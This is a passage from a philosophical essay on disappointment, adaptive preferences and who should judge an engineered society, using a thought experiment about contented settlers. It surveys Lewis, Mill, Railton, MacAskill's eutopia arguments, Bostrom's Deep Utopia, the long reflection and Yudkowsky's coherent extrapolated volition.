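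Public life brings its own disappointments, which Emery and Liu summarise in *Private-Public Cycle*. People imagine radical change and have trouble picturing a halfway result, so a partial success feels like a failure. Activists find that politics takes far more time than they had planned, while people who only vote find that it gives them too little to do. Corruption and compromise disillusion others. People then return to their private concerns, and the cycle begins again.

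#### Learning or swinging

If disappointment leads people to abandon what doesn't suit them, a society could choose badly and still end up somewhere it likes. Elster doubts that Hirschman's theory supports this hope. People who learn from disappointment get closer to what they really want, but Hirschman's citizens are more like someone who prefers Paris when in London and London when in Paris.

Whether a society improves by responding to disappointment depends on how strongly people react. Suppose a society would be happiest if people spent 50% of their free time on public affairs, and they now spend 90%. If each generation corrects half of the error, the figure falls to 70%, then 60%, then 55%. If each generation moves twice as far as it should, the figure goes to 10%, back to 90%, and then to 10% again, never getting closer to 50%.

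Emery and Liu turned the theory into a computer simulation, which produced the swings Hirschman described. This shows that his argument is consistent, but a model built from his assumptions can hardly test whether they are true. They also compared the simulation with voter turnout in the United States. Elster found the historical evidence in the book too thin to support a general theory of cycles, and one more data series from one country does little to change that.

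Another weakness Bianchi identifies is that people learn from disappointment what to give up but not what to take up instead, so a theory of change also needs to explain what attracts them. Bianchi finds an explanation in the work of the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who argued that people enjoy activities that keep offering something new to explore. On this view, a society that lets its members keep exploring might disappoint them less than one that gives them everything its founders thought they needed.

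Hirschman saw some good in disappointment. In a passage that McPherson (1984) quotes, he calls people who can be disappointed superior to the "rational actor" of economics, because they can imagine several kinds of happiness and leave one for another. He also thought that underestimating difficulties can be useful, since people who foresaw every problem might never attempt anything.

Whether disappointment leads a society to change course also depends on who is disappointed and what they can still change. Disappointed kibbutz members could vote or leave, and the rules changed within about a decade of the crisis. Several of the American founders no longer held power when they despaired, and they disagreed about the remedy, so they expressed much of their disappointment in letters. In China, the government itself was disappointed. It could let couples have more children but could not increase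 the number of women born in the 1990s.

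## Whose judgement makes an outcome disappointing

The founders of the United States and of the first kibbutzim could not choose what their grandchildren would want, but a later generation might be able to. Suppose ten thousand people settle an uninhabited planet, hoping to build a peaceful society that lasts, and have the technology to choose their descendants' preferences. Discontent led to war in the world they left, so they make every later generation easy to satisfy. The settlers love argument, invention and running their own affairs, and they take it for granted that their descendants will too.

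Five hundred years later, a million people live there. Machines grow the food and settle the disputes. People swim, eat with their friends and watch the same few hundred plays. Nobody has written a play for three centuries, and nobody knows or wants to know how the machines work. The founders would have been dismayed, although nearly everyone truthfully reports being very happy.

The settlement's founders aimed at lasting peace and contentment, and they got both. Whether the outcome is disappointing depends on the standard. One could judge it by the founders' wishes, the inhabitants' satisfaction, what people would want if they were fully informed about both ways of life, or a kind of value that does not depend on anyone's wishes.

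### The founders' wishes

The settlement is clearly disappointing when judged by the founders' wishes. They have some claim to judge it, because they took the risks and it failed to meet their expectations. But they also decided what other people would want. The novelist and critic C. S. Lewis warned against that kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943).

Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. People who use contraception, for example, decide who will exist without being able to ask them.

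1. Each generation shapes the next, and weakens the hold of earlier generations by rebelling against them.
2. If one generation gained complete control over heredity and education, it could make all its descendants into whatever it pleased.
3. Those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, however wonderful their machines, because somebody else would have settled in advance how they would use them.
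4. Even within the dominant generation, only a small minority would hold the power.

"Man's conquest of nature" would therefore end with a few hundred people ruling billions. Lewis called these few the Conditioners and thought they would differ from earlier teachers in their motives as well as their power. A Roman father who taught his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for his country believed it himself. He was passing on a moral law, which Lewis called the Tao, that he also had to obey. The Conditioners would decide what their descendants thought was good, so they could not base that decision on an idea of the good and would have only their impulses to guide them.

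The founders of the settlement are not quite Conditioners, because they acted on a sincere belief that peace is good. Lewis compared the older kind of teaching to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the newer kind to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The founders still resemble the poultry-keeper, because they gave their children a trait that they did not have or admire in themselves.

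#### Every upbringing shapes a child

Carlsmith replies that if no such moral law exists, Lewis's argument makes ordinary parents tyrants too. A mother who teaches her son to share cannot first check whether he would despise sharing if he thought about it. He is too young to have settled values, so there may be nothing to check.

Carlsmith also distinguishes altering a person from creating one. Suppose Alice cares only about making paperclips. Someone who breaks into her house at night and rewires her brain so that she loves joy instead has overridden her wishes, but creating Bob, who loves joy from the start, overrides nobody's wishes. Carlsmith thinks Bob is also free, even if his creator knew exactly what he would choose. This is a compatibilist view of freedom. All values have causes, so if that made people unfree, nobody would be free. Bob is free because he thinks things over and acts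 on what he cares about without being threatened.

This is a good reply to the charge of slavery, but it would also excuse founders who made their descendants servile, since they would not have overridden anyone's wishes either. Carlsmith himself does not think the distinction settles every worry about choosing other people's values. The comparison with parents also ignores how much more control the founders had. Children argue, meet other adults and leave home. Lewis was grateful that real children had been too stubborn for the educational schemes of Plato and Locke, but the founders removed most of that stubbornness from their descendants.

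In *The Invention of Man*, Jordan (2008) answers Lewis's claim that people who could change all their motives would have only impulse to guide them. Jordan argues that a person can judge one motive against the rest. A man deciding whether to remove his taste for chocolate can consider why he has it, what part it has played in his life and how it affects other people. But Jordan deliberately leaves aside the case in which a few people choose for everyone else, so his answer is more useful to people redesigning themselves than to people designing their descendants. He also warns that even if technology could restore someone's earlier state of mind, the person might no longer want it back. If the settlement lost its curiosity, for example, its archive could contain full instructions for restoring it that nobody wanted to read.

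Even if the founders had every right to shape their descendants, their dismay would be weak evidence that something had gone wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many past societies would be appalled by the modern world's loss of honour, loyalty and warrior virtues. Others thought it crucial that their own religion or empire dominate. If ancestors' dismay were enough to make a society a disappointment, nearly every society that has made moral progress would be one. Lewis would have judged both founders and descendants by a moral law that he believed did not depend on the wishes of either.

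### The inhabitants' satisfaction

The settlement is a success if judged by its inhabitants' satisfaction, though that satisfaction has an unusual origin. The inhabitants are the ones who have to live there, and it may seem arrogant to tell a million happy people that their lives are a disappointment.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asks why the satisfaction of people's wants should decide what is just if those wants adjust to whatever is available. He calls such preferences adaptive. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from grapes he doesn't want, even though he doesn't want them because he can't have them.

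The fox's preferences change unconsciously, which distinguishes this process from what Elster calls character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train their desires to fit the world, and the preface to the 2016 edition treats this as perfectly rational. The preface also notes that if people's preferences adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies.

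The settlement comes close to that limit. Suppose ordinary people report being content 90% of the time in a good society and 30% of the time in a bad one. A report of contentment then triples the odds that the society is good. If the settlers would report contentment 95% of the time in either, their reports don't change the odds. Their happiness is still real and may be valuable in itself, but it is almost no evidence of how good their society is in other respects.

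#### Whether the settlers are like the fox

Unlike the fox, who once wanted the grapes, the settlers never wanted what they lack. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would replace a man's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy. He would be under no illusion about the world and would be better off by every general measure of subjective well-being, but he might still refuse the pill out of loyalty to the people and projects he cares about now. The settlers had no earlier attachments to lose, so any objection to their contentment has to concern how they came to be content or what they are missing.

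Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because its influence is covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains their preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach. The settlers might pass this test, since the founders could have left a letter explaining exactly what they did and why, and the settlers could read it and remain content. But Colburn claims only that autonomy requires the absence of covert influence. He leaves open whether that is enough, so the settlers might still lack autonomy because they did not decide on their preferences.

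#### The charge of paternalism

Discounting people's satisfaction is risky because it allows outsiders to overrule them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes how philosophers have argued about this using real cases. Martha Nussbaum wrote about Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. It would be perverse to count her resignation as evidence that the marriage was good. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who veil in public and live in relative seclusion. They know that this limits their education and movement, but they value the modesty and social standing it signifies. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious impairment or outright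 coercion.

Some philosophers have tried to criticise a person's situation without insulting the person. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, identifies the problem as a failure to flourish, and treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among poor options. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, looks at which options a person has, whatever she prefers.

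These proposals work better for Vasanti than for the settlers. If a person has no money and nowhere to go, others can see which options she lacks and provide them. The settlers can enter the library whenever they like. If that counts as a real option, little is wrong with their situation on Terlazzo's approach. If it doesn't count, because the founders made sure nobody would want to go in, the complaint is about the settlers' nature rather than their circumstances. Khader's approach can support that complaint, but only with an account of what flourishing is for people designed to be easily content, and we can't derive that account from their satisfaction.

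### What fully informed people would want

Neither the founders nor the settlers have lived the other group's life. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed letting people who know both sides decide. He held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, apart from any sense of moral obligation. Mill thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagreed would know only his own side.

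Mill knew that some people who have experienced the higher pleasures settle for the lower ones. He argued that the capacity for nobler feelings is easily lost, and that these people had lost it before they chose. That may often be true, but if we treat everyone who prefers the easy life as unable to judge, no judgement can ever count in its favour.

Suppose researchers give 100 settlers the founders' curiosity for ten years, and give 100 people who resemble the founders the settlers' easy contentment for the same period. At the end, 90 of the settlers want to remain curious, and 95 of the others want to remain content. Everyone has now lived both ways, and nearly everyone prefers their current way of living. Mill's test can't settle which life is better, because the experience that qualifies them to judge has also changed what they want.

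#### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) refines Sidgwick's idea that a person's good is what they would want if they could foresee everything. In its example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances and no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

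The test is what the informed version would want the actual person to want, since the two have different needs. For example, a version of you that knew everything would not need a dictionary, but might still want you to buy one.

Railton's account handles mistakes about means well. If the settlers were drinking contaminated water, their informed versions would want them to stop. But a fully informed settler might understand mathematics and the thrill of discovery and still advise the others to go on swimming, because that suits the kind of people they are. A fully informed founder might advise making the settlers curious, and neither would be mistaken about the facts. The founders chose the makeup the informed settler starts with, so his advice partly reflects their design.

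#### Doubts about full information

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one judge could appreciate every life they have to compare. A judge who has never lived anything similar to a life may not learn from a description what it is like. Living each life in turn doesn't solve the problem, because some lives depend on ignorance. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. A judge who has already been a surgeon and a sailor cannot experience that life the way she does. Erasing the judge's memory before each life would restore the ignorance, but the judge would eventually have to remember all the lives at once, and might then see each of them differently.

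Sobel also worries that a vastly better-informed judge might see an ordinary life the way most people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person living it would be better off dead. Such a judge might despise the settlement, but might also despise the founders' debates and inventions.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that facts affect people differently depending on their character. A cautious person and a bold one can learn the same things about mountaineering and draw opposite conclusions. Someone able to feel the full appeal of every possible life would need a very different character from the person they are advising, so it is unclear why that person should defer to them. For example, a settler who could fully feel the founders' ambition would no longer be easily contented.

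Despite these objections, people make better decisions when they know more, and they can learn that milk is bad for them without knowing everything. The objections are most serious when the options would produce different kinds of people, which is the kind of choice the founders faced.

#### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies these choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire. You can't know beforehand what it is like, but all your friends who have done it recommend it. Their testimony is hard to use, because the change also altered what they care about. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Becoming a vampire would be both. Her main real-life example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia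 of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, is having a first child, which often reshapes a parent's priorities around the child.

People usually make a major decision by imagining each outcome and choosing the one they expect to value most. Paul argues that this method fails here because they can't imagine the experience accurately and don't know which preferences to use. She suggests that a person might instead choose in order to discover who they will become. Someone could have a child for that reason, but the founders could not have made their choice for it, because they would be dead before there was much to discover.

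In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good from another. Before a transformative experience, the person may have good reason to avoid acquiring the preference, but afterwards satisfying it may be better for them than the alternatives. By analogy, the founders could have made a mistake in creating easily contented people, and it could still be wrong to force curiosity on those people five hundred years later, because doing so would harm them.

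#### Weighing different selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who have to decide together. Each self gives each option a value, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average:

V(option) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u is the value a particular self gives the option, w is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew thinks people have some freedom in setting the weights.

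The founders and settlers are different people, but the same calculation shows how much depends on whose judgement is used. Suppose the founders value a contented society at 20 and a curious one at 80. Contented settlers would value their own society at 95. Curious settlers, who would be harder to please, would value theirs at 70.

| Weight given to the founders | Contented society | Curious society |
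|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5 | 75 |
| 29% | 73 | 73 |
| 1% | 94 | 70 |

The curious society wins only if the founders have more than about 29% of the weight. If every individual counted equally, ten thousand founders would have about 1% of the weight against a million settlers, and the contented society would win easily.

The method makes the disagreement precise, but a serious weakness is that choosers who can also design the future judges can raise the score of almost any society by creating people who will value it more. The calculation also requires a common scale for comparing a founder's 80 with a settler's 95. Pettigrew's proposal is more convincing for one person's life, where the different selves belong to the same person and nobody can set a future self's values at will.

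### Value that does not depend on anyone's wishes

Some philosophers accept an objective list theory, on which knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty are good for people whether or not people want them. They would judge the settlement without consulting the founders, the settlers or an informed version of either. The main theories of well-being lead to different verdicts on the settlement.

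| Theory | What makes a life go well | The settlers' lives |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasant experiences | Very good, though greater pleasures may be possible |
| Preference satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Close to perfect |
| Objective list | Also goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty | Rich in friendship, poor in knowledge and achievement |

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe that these theories rarely disagree about how to help people today, since money, health and education improve most lives on all of them. The theories diverge when a society can design the beings who will live in it. If people then act on the wrong theory, they could waste most of what the future might have contained without feeling that anything is missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possibility very like the settlement, in which people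 engineer their offspring to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

#### A pleasant world that misses most of what is possible

Moorhouse and MacAskill start from a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and very happily, on Earth or beyond. They have replaced war with bargaining, restored nature and almost eliminated the suffering of animals and digital minds. Most people would consider this about as good as the future could be.

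Moorhouse and MacAskill rate futures on a scale. Human extinction, with no valuable successor, scores 0. A "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between those two outcomes. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it scores more than 0.9.

They then list mistakes that abundance would not fix. A society might have far too few people or far too many, depending on how an additional happy life affects the value of the world. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might consist almost entirely of identical lives when variety was important.

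Often no option is safe. If people own digital minds as they own software now, those minds may fare much worse than they could have. If digital minds get the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster on the view that human values are especially important.

History makes these worries more credible. Slavery and the subjugation of women seemed acceptable to many people at the time, sometimes even to the victims. Most moral outlooks today also imply that the world is going badly wrong, although they disagree about how. Environmentalists point to the loss of species, religious conservatives to the decline of faith, and people concerned about animals to the tens of billions living in misery on farms.

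#### Multiplying instead of adding

One mistake could remove much of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors instead of their sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to the life of a person who has good friends, interesting work and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression, which spoils much of the value of the rest.

The settlement might score as follows, with 1 as the best possible result for each factor. The numbers are illustrative.

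| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.95 |
| Safety | 0.95 |
| Equality | 0.90 |
| Friendship | 0.80 |
| Understanding and achievement | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.73** |
| **Product** | **0.03** |

If the society's value is the sum of the factors, the founders achieved nearly three-quarters of what was possible. If it is the product, they achieved about 3%, and raising understanding from 0.05 to 0.5 would make the society ten times as valuable.

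Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider futures in which each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product of N factors is 1/2^N. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03. In that case, a future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48, while one better than 75% scores only 0.034. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 2% of futures would reach half the value of the 99.9th-percentile future.

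#### Views that make the target narrow

The second argument in *No Easy Eutopia* is about how the value people can create grows with the resources they control, and it does not depend on multiplying factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few likely futures are mostly great according to it, and "easygoing" if many are.

| How value grows | What a mostly great future requires |
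|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Using most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, in almost exactly the best way |
| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same |
| Up to a low limit on humanity's contribution, with good and bad things counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Up to a low limit on humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad things from good | Far less, so this view is easygoing |

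On the first view, even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. The second view gives nearly the same result because the universe is so large that humanity's contribution would cover only a very short stretch of the curve, where even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight.

Suppose that, on the third view, one star system of flourishing people gets halfway to the upper limit. If good and bad count symmetrically, one star system of suffering gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars within reach, with flourishing people at every star but one and suffering at that one, would score at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

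The last view avoids this problem but has a strange implication. If a future contained millions of galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness to make the whole no better than extinction, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* does not conclude that a great future is unlikely. It compares reaching one to powered flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at the ones that can.

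#### Objections

Many people will reject the conclusion because of what it implies about gambling. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), an online summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They admit that people intuitively strongly favour the guarantee, but think this intuition is mistaken. A reader could reasonably trust the intuition instead. Intuitions about numbers as large as 10²² are unreliable, but so are theories that nobody has tested at that scale, and most people are more confident that the gamble is reckless than that value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies.

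The model of multiplied factors also assumes that the factors are independent. If all five always rose and fell together, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times the 1/32 expected under independence. Some correlation is plausible, since a society that reasons well about one moral question will probably reason well about others.

Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary, points out that extreme fragility makes the future harder to improve. Correcting one factor out of many leaves the others wrong, so the result is still an extreme failure. He thinks there is more to gain in worlds where better knowledge and bargaining lead people to get things right systematically. MacAskill agrees if there are a hundred factors, but thinks that if there are about five, it might be worth improving them one by one.

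Another commenter, OscarD, suggests multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population that rises more and more slowly. One more happy star system would then hardly change the total, so the strange jump disappears. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a view of this kind, and that it has other faults. In particular, it would probably imply that near-term human extinction is good, because the worst possible futures would outweigh the best.

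Someone unsure which view is right could average the views' scores. If they give equal credence to three views that score the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is about 0.53, so the utopia barely counts as mostly great. But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, someone using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight. Forethought finds that absurd. The methods it considers more plausible give unbounded views more influence, which makes a mostly great future a narrow target again, but these methods imply different answers about which gambles are worth taking.

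The main difficulty with applying this standard to the settlement is that it measures distance from the best possible future, while disappointment means falling short of what the choosers expected. If value grows with the number of galaxies, the planet of brilliant, argumentative settlers the founders hoped for would be about as great a failure as the society they got, because both would miss nearly all the possible value. Only a standard that gives great weight to curiosity or understanding, even on one small planet, supports the founders' particular complaint.

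It is also hard to know what has value independently of anyone's wishes. MacAskill says that people who don't believe in objective value can read the argument as a claim about the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This reading makes the argument acceptable to many more readers, but the answer then depends on idealised judges again, with all the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati describe.

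### When nobody can feel disappointed

The founders changed one trait, whereas the civilisation Bostrom imagines in *Deep Utopia* (2024) can change any part of human nature. It has developed superintelligence safely, governs itself well and has as much wealth as it can use. Nobody's effort is necessary for any practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumentality". In *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), Hammerton explains that machines can do better than people even at most of the things people do to improve themselves. Hammerton calls the resulting threat existentialist rather than existential, because people would survive but might have nothing to live for.

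Boredom would not be a serious problem, because people could adjust their brains to feel lasting bliss, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. If bliss seemed empty, they could add a feeling of profound meaning, like the one some people have during mystical experiences. The inhabitants would then be satisfied by definition, and an observer could learn no more from their satisfaction than from the settlers'. The remaining worry is that their feelings would not be justified, since someone could feel deep purpose while staring at a wall.

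Bostrom offers a series of answers for people with increasingly strict demands, and Alexander doubts several of them.

| What people might still demand | Bostrom's answer | A doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Something worth enjoying | Great art and scientific truths, with minds improved enough to appreciate them | People who live for a billion years might exhaust what is interesting |
| Difficulty and the chance of failure | Sports and games, or climbing Everest without help | Perfect knowledge of genes and training could make results predictable |
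| Making a difference to someone | One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest | The need is artificial |
| A purpose that nobody invented for the occasion | Religious ritual, or honouring a dead grandmother's wishes | Much more intelligent people might find out which religion, if any, is true |

Alexander is most impressed by a brief suggestion that there could be zones without the protections of utopia, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. He asks what should happen if the climber changes his mind and calls for help. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, but if they don't, the society lets someone die to honour a preference he no longer has. This is like the conflict between founders and settlers, except that it occurs within one person's life and might last only a few minutes.

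Bostrom's book also tells of a rich man who leaves his fortune to benefit his space heater. The heater has no preferences, so the trustees connect it to an AI and gradually turn it into a superintelligent being. Near the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the newly aware heater had asked to become an ordinary heater again. Its wishes could not have guided the original decision, because it had none until the trustees gave it some. The founders of the settlement likewise could not have been guided by the wishes of people who did not yet exist.

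What a perfect version of this world would still lack depends on what its inhabitants believe. If they wrongly feel needed, fully informed people might want to correct the mistake. If they know that nobody needs them and have redesigned themselves not to mind, they are not mistaken, and neither a hedonist nor someone who counts only satisfied preferences would find anything missing. Someone with an objective list of goods might say the inhabitants lack achievement, or being of real use to other people. Alexander remarks that most people today don't transform society either, and we don't usually call their lives failures. But many of them raise children, look after the sick or do work that somebody depends on, and in Bostrom's world machines could do all of that better.

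Even if hedonism were true, a society without felt disappointment would also have a practical problem. Parents on the kibbutzim demanded an end to the children's houses because they were unhappy with them. The settlers don't feel such unhappiness, so if the founders were wrong to think that peace requires contentment, or if the machines slowly began to make worse decisions, nobody would feel any need to look for the evidence, even if it were easy to find.

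## Choosing how to decide instead of choosing an end state

People who doubt their own judgement can still try to steer the long-run future by choosing how their descendants will decide, rather than choosing an outcome for them. The founders of the imaginary settlement, for example, could have left human nature unchanged, kept the peace by other means, and required a review of the whole arrangement every fifty years.

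Such proposals fix some things to keep others open. The four below range from ordinary politics to a design for a superintelligent AI.

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Piecemeal reform** (Karl Popper) | People's ability to criticise and reverse reforms | Every goal beyond the next few problems | Citizens and governments, one problem at a time |
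| **The long reflection** (Toby Ord and William MacAskill) | Safety from catastrophe, and a halt to irreversible steps | What humanity finally aims for | Humanity as a whole, after a very long debate |
| **Coherent extrapolated volition** (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | The procedure an AI starts with | Everything else, including whether to keep the procedure | Idealised versions of everyone now alive, as the AI models them |
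| **Viatopia** (MacAskill) | Conditions that help with almost any goal | The destination | Not yet specified, though MacAskill wants power widely spread |

### What waiting is worth

Each proposal puts off some decisions, and an example shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose a society must choose between plans A and B, and only one will suit the people who live under it. The right plan is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. On the evidence, A has a 60% chance of being right, so choosing A permanently has an expected value of 0.6.

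The society could instead run a reversible trial. The trial identifies the right plan 75% of the time, whichever plan that is, but uses up a tenth of the value. Running the trial before choosing is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which is better than choosing now.

But a rival might impose a worthless outcome while the trial runs. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth 0.675 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.6 once q passes about 11%. Over a thirty-year trial, that is a risk of about 0.4% a year. If the trial took ten thousand years and the other figures stayed the same, the risk would have to stay below about one in 85,000 a year.

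The trial also has to be informative. If it were right only 60% of the time, following it would be no better than choosing A immediately. It has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to make up for what the society gives up to run it.

The value of a trial also depends on how confident the society is beforehand. A society that began 80% sure of A should ignore this trial, because even a result in favour of B would leave A with a 57% chance of being right. That is reasonable if the 80% is justified, but an overconfident society will skip a trial it needed.

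### Popper's small reforms

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted "piecemeal engineering" with utopian planning. The piecemeal reformer looks for the most urgent evils, changes one institution at a time and watches for side effects. One of his arguments against utopian planning was that rebuilding a whole society takes longer than a planner's lifetime, so if the next generation doesn't share the ideal, people may have suffered for it in vain.

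The method works best when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. That was true of kibbutz pay rules, but much less true of China's one-child policy.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, compares piecemeal reform to climbing by always taking the next step up, which can leave a walker on a small hill with a much higher one across the valley. MacAskill also thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, so people will need a way to rank them. They can't decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer just by solving problems one by one.

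### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. People should then reflect together on what they want, and only afterwards try to achieve it. Until they are confident about the broad aim, they should avoid steps that could commit them permanently, such as redesigning human biology.

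Ord has a good reason for putting security first. He estimates the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six (about 17%), which is above the 11% limit in the example. If choosing a plan now would end that danger, a century of reflection would not be worth the risk.

MacAskill's version includes experiments as well as debate. Societies would try different ways of life, and people could move between them. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes his suggestion that migration gives at least some evidence of which society is better for the migrants. It also points out that this conflicts with his suggestion that international rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. If the most attractive country has to close its borders, migration no longer shows where people want to live.

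The same essay argues that a pause in growth could make people worse at thinking. Hunters, engineers and merchants find out quickly when they are wrong, but a society devoted to philosophy would get much less of this feedback. Without growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, and would have more reason to use moral arguments as weapons. The risk is plausible but applies to a strict version of the proposal. The essay accepts that MacAskill may not have meant to stop economic growth, and a society could postpone settling other stars while its science and industry continued to advance.

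#### Hanson's objection

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson argues that irreversible change is far more common than the proposal assumes. Within a few decades, many small, reversible choices can add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. For example, nobody decided to build the modern world around cars, but removing them now would mean rebuilding most cities. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war. Ord hopes for only minimal binding international rules, but Hanson thinks a long reflection would require an actual world government.

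Hanson also expects that people would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, small groups could prolong it indefinitely. If 100 groups all had to agree, and each had an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance of unanimity would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Felix Stocker wonders in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) why people who had managed to do philosophy together for ten thousand years would ever want to stop.

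These objections are strong against a pause of thousands of years but weaker against a short delay to a few decisions, which Hanson himself thinks might be possible. MacAskill now says that reflection may not need to take long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. A shorter pause would be easier to maintain, but it would leave people less time to live with anything they tried.

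### Coherent extrapolated volition

A more radical proposal has an AI do the reflecting on humanity's behalf. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wanted the first superintelligent AI to distinguish in the same way between what all of humanity asks for and what it wants, roughly as follows.

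1. The AI models what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together.
2. It checks how far it can trust each result. A result is less trustworthy if it is hard to predict, if it contradicts itself, or if the actual person would find it incomprehensible.
3. It looks for wishes on which these idealised people strongly agree.
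4. It uses the result to decide what should happen next. They might want a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no such AI at all, in which case it shuts down.

The third step considers how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky first suggested that steering toward a particular future should require more agreement than ruling one out. Later in the same essay, he worried that such rules would make the starting procedure too hard to replace, and he stopped treating them as essential to it.

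Yudkowsky's main reason for this design is that programmers make moral mistakes. If they gave an AI ten commandments, people might spend eternity regretting whatever was missing from the list. His design would still give programmers a great deal of influence, because they would define what counts as an idealised wish and whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky admits this, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

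#### Checking the answer

The programmers might want to look at the outcome before letting the AI act on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would examine the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify the judge. The America of 2000 would have appalled many Americans of 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge might therefore block moral progress by rejecting anything shocking, but would provide little protection by accepting whatever the AI can justify.

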